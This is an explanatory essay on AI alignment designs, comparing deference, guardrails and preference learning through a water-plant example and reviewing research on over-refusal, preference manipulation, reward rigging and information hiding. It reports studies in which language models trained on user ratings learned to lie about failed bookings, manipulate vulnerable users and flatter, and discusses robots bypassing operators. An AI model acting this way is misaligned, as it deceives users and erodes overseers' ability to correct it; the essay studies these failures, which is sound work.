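An earlier design, from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), builds caution into the agent itself. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.

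With β = 0.95, such an agent at the water plant has to consider both theories, because τ1 has a probability of only 0.9. Flushing does worst under τ2, where it gives −34 on average over the two kinds of operator, while leaving the valves shut gives 0. The agent therefore doesn't flush on its own initiative. If the probability of τ2 fell to 0.02, τ1 would have a probability of 0.98, so the agent could ignore τ2 and would flush. With β = 0.99, it would still have to consider τ2 and would not flush.

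An agent like this could easily get stuck, so it has a mentor, either a person or an existing policy that people trust. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's expected value under those models exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also lets the mentor choose if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible in Cohen and Hutter's set-up.

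They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before and that a simple enough computation can detect. The agent also considers a model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, this "doom" model makes the same predictions as the true model, so no observation can count against it. While it remains among the agent's top models, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor.

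The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior of the doom model. If that prior is 0.001, this bound is below 5% only when β is above 0.99995.

If this agent is pessimistic enough, it probably won't cause a kind of harm that has never happened before, such as killing all the fish in a river, even if its designers never thought of that harm. But it will also avoid good events that have never happened, and may leave all of them to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter also mention a 2003 experiment in which Gaskett found that always assuming the worst did more harm than good. In Cohen and Hutter's own design, β controls how pessimistic the agent is, but the general version takes too much computation to run.

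Unlike the operator in the off-switch game, the mentor doesn't have to judge the machine's plan. She only has to avoid causing a catastrophe when she chooses an action herself. This is easier in one respect, because Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster. But a mentor who would flush the reservoir without hesitating offers no protection. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could also help when a guardrail is overcautious, by demonstrating actions that are not harmful.

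### Deference and refusal compared

The choice between deferring to the operator and refusing the flush can now be put in numbers. The probability of τ2 is 0.10 again, and the operator makes no mistakes about what she wants:

| | Flush at once | Ask the operator | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fish die | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Chance of an outcome worth −100 to the operator | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
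| Expected value to the operator | 5.6 | 6.0 | 0 |

Asking is best for the operator, because an operator with objective θB can veto the flush, but the fish still die 6% of the time. Refusing protects the fish completely, and the only one worse off is an operator with objective θA, who cares just about output and would have gained 10.

Compared with asking, refusing lowers the operator's expected payoff by 6.0 but removes a 6% chance of killing the fish. Refusing is therefore better overall only if the fish's death would harm other people by more than 6.0/0.06 = 100. An assistance game that includes only the operator ignores this harm, while a guardrail can protect those people if whoever defined harm considered them.

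Under deference, the operator decides about each flush when the machine proposes it. With a guardrail, people decide beforehand what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of what counts as harm a normative decision and want humans to make it. A guardrail therefore still depends on human judgement, but not necessarily that of the person using the system.

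Deference also requires a competent person to be available. With these numbers, the machine stops asking if the operator is wrong more than 6.25% of the time, and the risk to the fish returns to 0.10. A guardrail would refuse whether the operator was attentive, careless or asleep, but it depends on the accuracy of its own estimate. If it estimated the chance of dead fish at 0.04, it would allow the flush with no further check.

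The two designs also use different knowledge. A guardrail may draw on chemistry that the operator doesn't know, but it can't use a laboratory report in the operator's drawer unless someone gives it the report. If its information establishes that the cleaning agent is harmless, an assistance-game robot may have a reason to bypass the operator, whereas a guardrail with the same information would allow the flush.

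A threshold for single actions can also let risks build up. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow a 4% risk, but 25 independent risks of that size give a 64% chance of at least one disaster. Bengio and colleagues (2026) therefore set a second limit for the whole time a system is in use. One of their suggestions is a risk budget that each permitted action partly uses up. They leave the details to future work.

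### When refusing is not safe

The figures so far assume that nothing bad happens if the valves stay shut. Suppose instead that bacteria are growing in the reservoir. If the plant doesn't flush it, there is a 20% chance that people in the town will fall ill. Flushing lowers the total chance of harm to people or fish to 10%. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 5% would block the flush and leave the town with the larger risk.

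The 2026 version of the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it withholds the answer. It blocks the answer only if answering raises the logarithm of the odds by at least a set amount. It would allow this flush, because the odds of harm fall from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. This works only if the definition of harm includes illness in the town. If the definition covers only fish, the guardrail will still block the flush.

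Bengio and colleagues limit their analysis to cases in which withholding an answer is the conservative choice. They say that designers of an agent that acts in the world need a conservative default for when the guardrail rejects a plan. At the water plant, the default might be to leave the valves shut and warn the town to boil its water. For a car in fast traffic, stopping suddenly could be the worst option. In 2025 they suggested handing control to a simpler AI that stays within narrow limits, or referring the decision to a person. Referring the decision makes refusal depend on a competent human again, though less often than if the machine asked about every action.

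Unnecessary refusals also have downsides, which a fixed threshold ignores. A guardrail with a fixed threshold will block a flush with a 10% risk whether the flush would save a few dollars or prevent an epidemic, unless the guardrail also counts the harm of not flushing. Lowering the threshold protects better against the harms the guardrail covers, but it also blocks more useful actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem because they have no limit on how far their cautious estimates can exceed the true risk.

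Some over-refusal may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the rules. If no algorithm can, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't show how often a guard would make mistakes on the requests people actually send, and such mistakes could be very rare.

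Too many refusals could also make a guardrail less safe, because the companies that use it would have a reason to raise the threshold or switch it off. This matters for LawZero because it wants companies to adopt its method. Patriquin reports that one of LawZero's staff hopes to work with developers such as Cohere to build the method into their models. Those developers would then help decide how often their customers' requests are refused.

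## Whether human objectives are one more unknown in a world model

Someone had to specify that the water plant's guardrail should count dead fish as harm. A system that learns chemistry from evidence might also learn what people want, including what they would regard as harm. Objective uncertainty would then be part of theory uncertainty. The mathematics allows this, but the two designs would still be different.

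### One posterior for people and chemistry

People are part of the world, so a theory of the world can cover what they want as well as what chemicals do. Such a theory is a pair (θ, τ), and Bayes' rule applies to the pair:

P(θ, τ | D) ∝ P(D | θ, τ) × P(θ, τ)

In Scientist AI, human objectives can be treated as one more unknown in the world model. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues count "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" as a valid statement about the world, so the Predictor can give it a probability. Bengio and colleagues also want a guardrail to consider different readings of an instruction, and these readings can be part of a theory too. In the 2024 paper on bounding harm, Bengio and colleagues include any ambiguity about the word "harm" in the posterior over theories.

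A machine with a joint posterior can also learn things that it would miss with two separate ones. Suppose the operator knows from a laboratory report whether the cleaning agent kills fish, and the machine hasn't seen the report. The machine asks whether it may flush, and she says no. She wants to say no only if the fish would die and she cares about them, and she gives the wrong answer 1% of the time.

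| Theory | Operator | Before | After she says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ1, harmless | θA, output only | 0.54 | 0.110 |
| τ1, harmless | θB, also the fish | 0.36 | 0.073 |
| τ2, fish die | θA, output only | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| τ2, fish die | θB, also the fish | 0.04 | 0.805 |

Her answer raises the probability that she cares about the fish from 0.40 to 0.88 and the probability that the cleaning agent is deadly from 0.10 to 0.82. A machine that used her answer only to update P(θ) would learn nothing about the cleaning agent.

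### Two roles for the same belief

In an assistance game, the machine picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(θ, τ | D) × U(a; θ, τ)

where U(a; θ, τ) is what the action is worth to a person with objective θ if theory τ is true. Because θ is inside U, it determines what the machine tries to achieve. If P(θB) rises far enough, the machine starts to protect the fish.

The Predictor can hold the same probabilities. If someone asks whether the operator cares about the fish, it adds up the two entries for θB and returns 0.88, but it doesn't then do anything for the fish or for her. Bengio and colleagues distinguish making honest predictions about agents from being an agent that chooses its predictions to influence what happens.

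An assistance-game machine with the wrong posterior over θ therefore works towards the wrong outcome, and if it is confident enough, it may stop deferring to the person who could correct it. The same mistake in a Predictor produces a wrong answer, which does damage only if a person or a program relies on it.

A program that used the Predictor to find the action the operator would like best, and then took that action, would undo this separation. P(θ) would again guide the program's behaviour, much as in an assistance game, but the program would ask the operator questions only if someone had programmed it to.

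### The definition of harm decides the outcome

A guardrail uses the Predictor's answers to block actions, so it needs a yes-or-no event to ask about. The 2024 paper shows where people's objectives could come in. For an action a in state s,

P(harm | s, a, τ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, τ) × P(harm | s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The first factor is a matter of chemistry. The second says whether a state counts as harmful, and it may or may not refer to what somebody wants. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a language model with knowledge of human preferences could supply it, "perhaps unreliably". Their method also needs some source of data about harm, which they leave to future work.

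At the water plant, with the original probabilities and a threshold of 0.05, the definition settles whether the valves open:

| Definition of harm | Probability | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The fish die | 0.10 | Refuse |
| The operator would object to the result | 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Allow |
| Most people in the town would object to the result | 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07 | Refuse |

(The last row assumes a probability of 0.7 that most people in the town care about the fish.)

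The chemistry is the same in every row, but under the second definition the guardrail's decision also depends on what the system has learned about the operator. After one morning with the slow outlet, the probability of θB was 0.69, which would raise the chance of an objection to 0.069 and lead to a refusal. If the probability that she cared only about output instead rose to 1, the chance of an objection would fall to zero and the guardrail would not protect the river.

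Designers may not say clearly which definition they mean. Let w be the probability that by "harm" they meant dead fish, and 1 − w the probability that they meant an objection from the operator. A guardrail that averages over the two readings gets 0.10w + 0.04(1 − w), which exceeds 0.05 whenever w is above 1/6. It therefore refuses even if the objection reading is four times as likely as the dead-fish reading. A guardrail that refuses conservatively could do so at an even lower w. This helps protect against careless wording, but only if the system considers the intended reading.

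Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of definition to people. They wrote in 2026 that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think an imperfect definition will do, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. Training never rewards the Predictor for avoiding the event, so a poor definition doesn't give it a poor goal.

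That is a good reason not to worry about the Predictor, but the guardrail may be checking a capable agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes. If harm is defined as the fish dying, the agent might find a cheaper chemical that leaves them alive but sterile. The agent would then be putting optimisation pressure on the definition, however disinterested the Predictor was.

### Why wants are harder to infer than chemistry

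A theory of the cleaning agent is enough to predict what will happen in a tank of fish, but a theory of what the operator wants predicts nothing until combined with a theory of how she acts on her wants. If she opens the fast outlet, she may not care about the fish, or she may care but not know that silt harms them, or she may have been half asleep.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious this problem is. Their argument goes as follows:

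1. A *reward function* R gives the value of each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns R into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is what she would do in every situation.
2. Suppose the machine already knows π perfectly, so it can't learn anything by watching her for longer.
3. Every possible R still fits her with some planner. One such planner ignores R and always produces π.
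4. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, the one that takes the shortest computer program to write down. But absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, mistakes included. Each takes only slightly more text than π itself, and no pair can be much shorter than π, because applying p to R produces π.
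5. Any sensible pair also has a mirror image, in which she wants the exact opposite and her planner always gets it backwards. Reversing both takes hardly any extra text, so simplicity can't tell R from −R.
6. A sensible pair is probably much longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

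The last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence from psychology. They prove the other steps, assuming a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair was a single symbol, but only if they already knew the right pair. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

In the Boltzmann model, the mirror image comes from reversing the signs of both β and the operator's values, which leaves exp(βQ) unchanged. With β = 1, an operator who values the fast outlet at −1 and the slow one at 1 opens the slow one with probability 0.88. An operator with β = −1 who values the fast outlet at 1 and the slow one at −1 opens the slow one with the same probability. She wants to harm the fish but usually chooses the outlet she values less. Both hypotheses predict the same behavior, so watching the operator for more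 mornings can't change the odds between them. If the machine had started with equal odds, the average reward would be zero for both outlets and it would have no reason to prefer either. The machine in the earlier example concluded that its operator probably cared about the fish only because its designers had assumed that β was positive.

Chemistry can also have rival theories that fit all possible observations. This matters less for a guardrail, since theories that predict the same observations also predict the same thing about whether the fish die. But the pairs containing R and −R predict the same behavior from the operator and still imply opposite actions for anyone trying to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is therefore a bigger problem for a machine that has to act on R. A guardrail that predicts whether she will press the stop button can use either pair, but one that estimates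 whether she will be worse off needs the correct pair.

Scientist AI uses a simplicity prior of the kind they tested, in which a hypothesis's probability halves with each extra bit in its description. Such a prior could produce a system that predicts people's behavior very well but is poor at identifying what they want. (Mindermann is also a co-author of the 2025 Scientist AI paper.)

### Ways around the result

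People often infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions that don't come from observation or simplicity alone. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, cover which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They propose to find a minimal set, build it in, and learn the rest from data. A Boltzmann model with a positive β is one such assumption, but a crude one, because people's mistakes are systematic as well as random.

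Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend a different assumption, *resource rationality*, which treats apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and attention. Someone who takes the first carton of milk on the shelf may still want the freshest one but not think it worth checking every date. Under this assumption, it is less likely that an operator always does the opposite of what she wants, since being short of time wouldn't explain that. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that it "may" avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a related idea, that biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly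 the same as evolution's.

An observer could also look at how people reach their decisions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. She acts the same way in both cases but follows different steps, so an observer who saw those steps could tell which objective she had. This works only if the observer knows which part of the process represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour, and nobody has labelled those parts in a human brain.

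Scientist AI can also learn from text, which is full of people explaining what others wanted and why they failed to get it. A system that learned how people use the word "wants" would pick up many of their normative assumptions. Hardly anyone, for example, would describe the operator as trying and failing to kill fish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models may already approximate the meanings of many such words, although they consider language models alone to be poor models of people. The theorem still applies to what people say they want, since speech is behaviour too and the mirror-image operator would misreport her wishes.

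This is probably the best reply LawZero could give, and it may be enough for everyday cases. It would give the system the ordinary human view of what people want, but that view is not always consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which the order of survey questions changed what people said about their own values.

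More computing power won't necessarily help, because it only brings the Predictor's answer closer to the correct posterior. If the data and the prior make R and −R equally probable, even a perfect Predictor would assign each a posterior probability of 0.5.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator has a definite objective, which the machine doesn't know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question this assumption as part of a wider criticism of the approach they call "preferentist", which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes that approach as the field's dominant technical paradigm.

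A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people sometimes have *preferential gaps*, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good either. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If the options were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one would settle the choice, but if there is a gap, it may not. They cite experiments that found such gaps in real people, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

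Suppose the operator cares about the fish but can say only that losing them would be between 20 and 200 times as bad as losing one unit of output. If v is the loss, flushing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1v to her, which ranges from +7 to −11. An assistance-game machine would put a probability distribution over v. If it treated every value from 20 to 200 as equally likely, the average would be 110, flushing would be worth −2, and the machine would leave the valves shut. It might also keep asking her for a more exact figure that she doesn't have.

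In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that assistance games cannot represent a person who has no utility function, because in these games the person always has one and only its content is unknown. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no weighting of these values is correct, and there is no true θ for the machine to converge on.

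Designers could give the machine a richer set of hypotheses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers, and rewards with a separate score for each value. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because the machine eventually has to act and must then weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time.

Berlin's view is influential but contested, and Spizzirri treats it as more settled than it is. The weaker claim that people's preferences sometimes have gaps is better supported, and it is a less serious objection to using utility functions. An approximate utility function may be good enough for a limited task in which people are willing to trade one thing against another, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for such tasks. An approximation is a less reliable basis for a general-purpose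 assistant.

A world model has an advantage over the usual assistance game because its theories don't have to describe people as maximising anything. One theory could give the operator a utility function, and another could leave a gap in her preferences, so that "she prefers flushing" and "she prefers not flushing" were both false. The system could then be uncertain about whether θ exists. A guardrail built on the world model would still need a definition of harm and a threshold, and somebody would have to weigh the river against the plant's output to choose them.

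### What a guardrail relies on for "harm"

The Predictor is meant to work out for itself what is poisonous, but LawZero doesn't promise that it can do the same for moral claims, such as claims about what is harmful. The system records moral claims only as things people said. The accuracy argument that Bengio and colleagues give covers only claims with a definite truth value, and they leave open whether moral claims have one.

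Records of what people said might not be enough to settle a moral question. Someone who thinks that upbringing fully explains moral opinions will expect people to condemn torture whether or not it is wrong, so more records of people condemning it won't change that person's view of whether it is wrong. Spizzirri makes the related point that if there are objective moral facts, as moral realism holds, finding the right values becomes a problem of estimation, but nobody knows how to check the estimate.

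So a guardrail can check whether the fish will die, or whether most people in the town would object, but it can't check as reliably whether the flush would be wrong. People have to substitute a question that has a definite answer, and choosing that question is a moral judgement. If they ask whether the fish will die, they have decided that fish matter whatever the operator thinks. Asking whether the town would object means deciding whose opinions count, and they still need to specify whether those people would know about the chemistry.

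A definition can also go out of date. Spizzirri's example is an AI that learns to value transparency, understood as giving clear explanations. Later it becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. A guardrail whose designers had defined harm as the lack of a clear explanation would not block such explanations. Spizzirri mainly objects to specifications that stop changing, and this objection applies to a fixed definition of harm as much as to a fixed reward function.

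Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI negotiate standards for each role it fills, instead of having the AI try to infer everything they want. At the water plant, the town, the anglers and the plant's owners might agree on a limit on what may enter the river, which they could later revise. The guardrail would then only have to predict whether a flush would exceed that limit.

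## Incentives to change what people want

If the town can revise its limit on what may enter the river, a machine that would gain from a looser limit might try to talk the town into one. Any agent that learns its objective from people can raise this problem. Its results depend on what they want, what it learns about their wants and what they can see, and its actions may alter all of these. The machine at the water plant could:

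- change the operator's preferences, by persuading her to stop caring about the fish
- steer what it learns about her preferences, by choosing a question that will get a convenient answer
- hide information, such as an inspector's report of dead fish, so that she approves a flush she would otherwise veto

### Turning θB into θA

As before, the operator is θA with probability 0.6 and θB otherwise. θA values the flush at 10, while θB, who also cares about the fish, values it at −1, so asking for approval is worth 6. Now suppose the machine can first run a campaign that turns any θB operator into a θA operator, who will then approve the flush.

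| Preferences that decide what the flush is worth | Ask without a campaign | Run the campaign, then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has afterwards | 6 | 10 |
| Those she has now | 6 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5.6 |

The campaign gains 4 if the operator's later preferences count but loses 0.4 if her present ones do, because once converted, she approves a flush that she would now consider a loss. Either way, the campaign raises the chance that the fish die from 6% to 10%.

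Knowing more about the operator doesn't remove this incentive. If the machine were certain she was θB, it would expect 0 from asking and 10 from converting her first, so it would have even more to gain.

The basic assistance game rules out this problem by assuming that θ is fixed from the start. A campaign might change what the operator says, but the flush would still be worth −1 to her if she was θB. Because her preferences can't change in the robot's model, an optimal robot has no reason to try to change them.

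People's preferences change, and a machine built to treat them as fixed will misinterpret those changes. Suppose an operator's preferences change from θB to θA and she opens the fast outlet one morning. The machine lowers its probability of θB from 0.4 to about 0.10, because it treats her choice as evidence of what she wanted all along. Designers can let θ vary instead, but they then have to decide which θ the machine should serve.

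### Which preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, study this choice in a model where the AI's actions can change θ at every step. Here θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions.

In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Judging every recommendation by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one and draw him back if he loses interest.

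Serving a person's initial preferences can even give a system an incentive to change that person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. In the plant example, initial preferences were a safe standard only because converting the operator did nothing she initially valued.

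Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks preferences in, and can still reward changing them |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had at each moment without the AI | Can't aim to improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
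| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged | One that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have, all of which must rate the AI's plan at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only plan that qualifies |

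Each objective either risks unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful. For example, if a θA operator could ever become θB, ParetoUD would forbid the flush even if she wanted it now, because as θB she would value it at −1.

Changing how far ahead the system plans helps only with some kinds of influence. If a campaign to convert a θB operator has a value of −25 and each flush she then approves has a value of 10, the campaign is worthwhile only if the system plans over at least three flushes. A shorter planning horizon would remove that incentive, but it can encourage clickbait, which gains attention now and loses trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

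These difficulties arise even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows everyone's preferences and how they will change. Resolving uncertainty about people's objectives would therefore not settle which preferences to serve. The mathematics also cannot always distinguish good influence from bad. A frank conversation about the river and a frightening lie about the operator's job could both change θB into θA, with identical payoffs. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

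### Rigging what the machine learns

A machine can also leave people's preferences alone and steer its own conclusions about them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents might say:

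| What the child believes | Type of learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | None, because either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not the odds of hearing "banker" |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career |

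In an *uninfluenceable* process, the environment alone determines the right reward function, and the agent only gathers evidence about it. An *unriggable* process meets a weaker condition, that the sum

Σ P(h | π) × R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. Here h runs over the complete histories that could follow, and R̄(h) is the average of the reward functions the agent would then consider possible. The agent can't expect to push this average towards a reward that is easier to earn.

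The basic assistance game meets the stronger condition because it fixes θ before play begins. At the plant, the probability of θB starts at 0.4. It rises to 0.69 if the operator opens the slow outlet, which has a 51% chance, and falls to 0.10 if she opens the fast one. The average is 0.51 × 0.69 + 0.49 × 0.10 ≈ 0.4, so the machine can't expect watching her to shift the probability in either direction. This holds only if the machine updates correctly. A machine that took every answer at face value, but predicted how its wording would affect the answer, could gain by asking a leading question.

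Unriggability alone does not remove the incentive to change an objective. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play White or Black depending on a coin toss and earn a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can switch to earning the reward if its side loses. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is one half, so the switch does not count as rigging in the technical sense. But the program will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

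A riggable process can lead to choices that are worse by every standard the agent is considering. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor, although asking the father would avoid the penalty whichever career the child ends up in.

The researchers also trained agents on a small grid, where the correct goal was whatever the mother would say. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent avoided them, stayed evenly split between "doctor" and "banker", and went for the banker's money. This scored 4.9 by the agent's own estimate but −0.1 by the correct standard, while going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have scored 0.9. Being uncertain gave the agent a reason not to ask, because an answer would have replaced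 its mixed objective with one harder to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward as what the agent *would* have learned under some fixed default, such as always asking the mother. They compare this to telling a machine to pursue the goal that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on, so the machine would gain nothing by writing its own message. But they warn that a learning process that people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle much in advance. That makes it harder to add a line they forgot, which was Yudkowsky's worry about learning rules that nobody can edit.

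### Hiding information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares a human's payoff would ever interfere with what she observes. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given her more information. They find three reasons such an assistant might interfere in order to help her.

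One reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is to pass on something it knows. Suppose she wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which will work on her computer. If it can't send her a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from her list. If she knows how it filters the list, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. This motive disappears if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, or if it can freely tell her everything it knows and she understands it.

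Another motive for deceiving the user is to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing. The assistant could make one look like a graphics machine, and her choice would show which kind she prefers, which the assistant needs to know for a later decision. The deception serves her interests, but she might well object to it. Emmons and colleagues prove that it is unnecessary if she and the assistant can communicate freely.

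The assistant may also have an incentive to make a decision easier. In a third example, one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, while the full manual also gives the values. If the user follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she makes more mistakes when the difference in value looks small. With the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and earns about 3.93 on average, compared with 3.86 with the manual. This small advantage depends on the Boltzmann model describing her mistakes correctly.

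In a simulated shopping game, when the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect choosing for her. With a more reliable human, hiding products also wasted what she knew about them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product only did harm.

A system has the harmful motive when it gains from the user's approval rather than from the outcome. Suppose an assistant installs software on a remote machine with a 50% chance of success, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without an error log, she shouldn't run it, because it is worth −0.5 on average. With a log, she runs it only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average, so an assistant that shares her payoff switches the log on. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier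 work showing that RLHF can give a system a reason to hide error messages, since people rate work more highly when they don't see its failures.

An outsider may not be able to tell a helpfully filtered list from a self-serving one. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they withhold information and let users override them.

### Models trained on approval

In an assistance game, the human's approval is evidence about θ, and the payoff depends on what actually happens. Approval training instead rewards the approval itself, or a model's prediction of it. Emmons and colleagues describe RLHF as one algorithm for solving assistance games, because its purpose is to satisfy people's preferences. But if RLHF treats ratings as accurate, a failure that looks like a success gets the same reward as a real success.

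Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a ticket-booking tool failed and users couldn't see the failure, one model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In a therapy setting, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

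Two obvious fixes worked only partly. When another model filtered out problematic conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of their trips. Adding safety data improved scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. So the experiment shows that training can lead models to manipulate users when manipulation is rewarded, but not how often real users would reward it.

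There is also some evidence from real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage such responses.

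This is a warning about using ratings as a training target, but it doesn't show that ratings caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, not actual changes in users, and they note that some people may want to defer to an AI. They did find signs of real harm in a few cases, such as users who sent personal messages Claude had written and later regretted it, saying the words weren't their own.

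Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, is a milder and much more common problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Bengio attributes sycophancy to training on human approval, in which flattering text often scores better than true text.

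Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and the learned reward is one point higher for agreeing than for correcting the user. If training multiplies an answer's relative weight by e ≈ 2.72 for each extra point, the rate of agreement becomes

0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 0.54

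If correcting the user scored one point more instead, the rate would fall to about 0.14. Training therefore amplifies a bias that comes from the people who rate the answers. But under strong optimisation, a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement by just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

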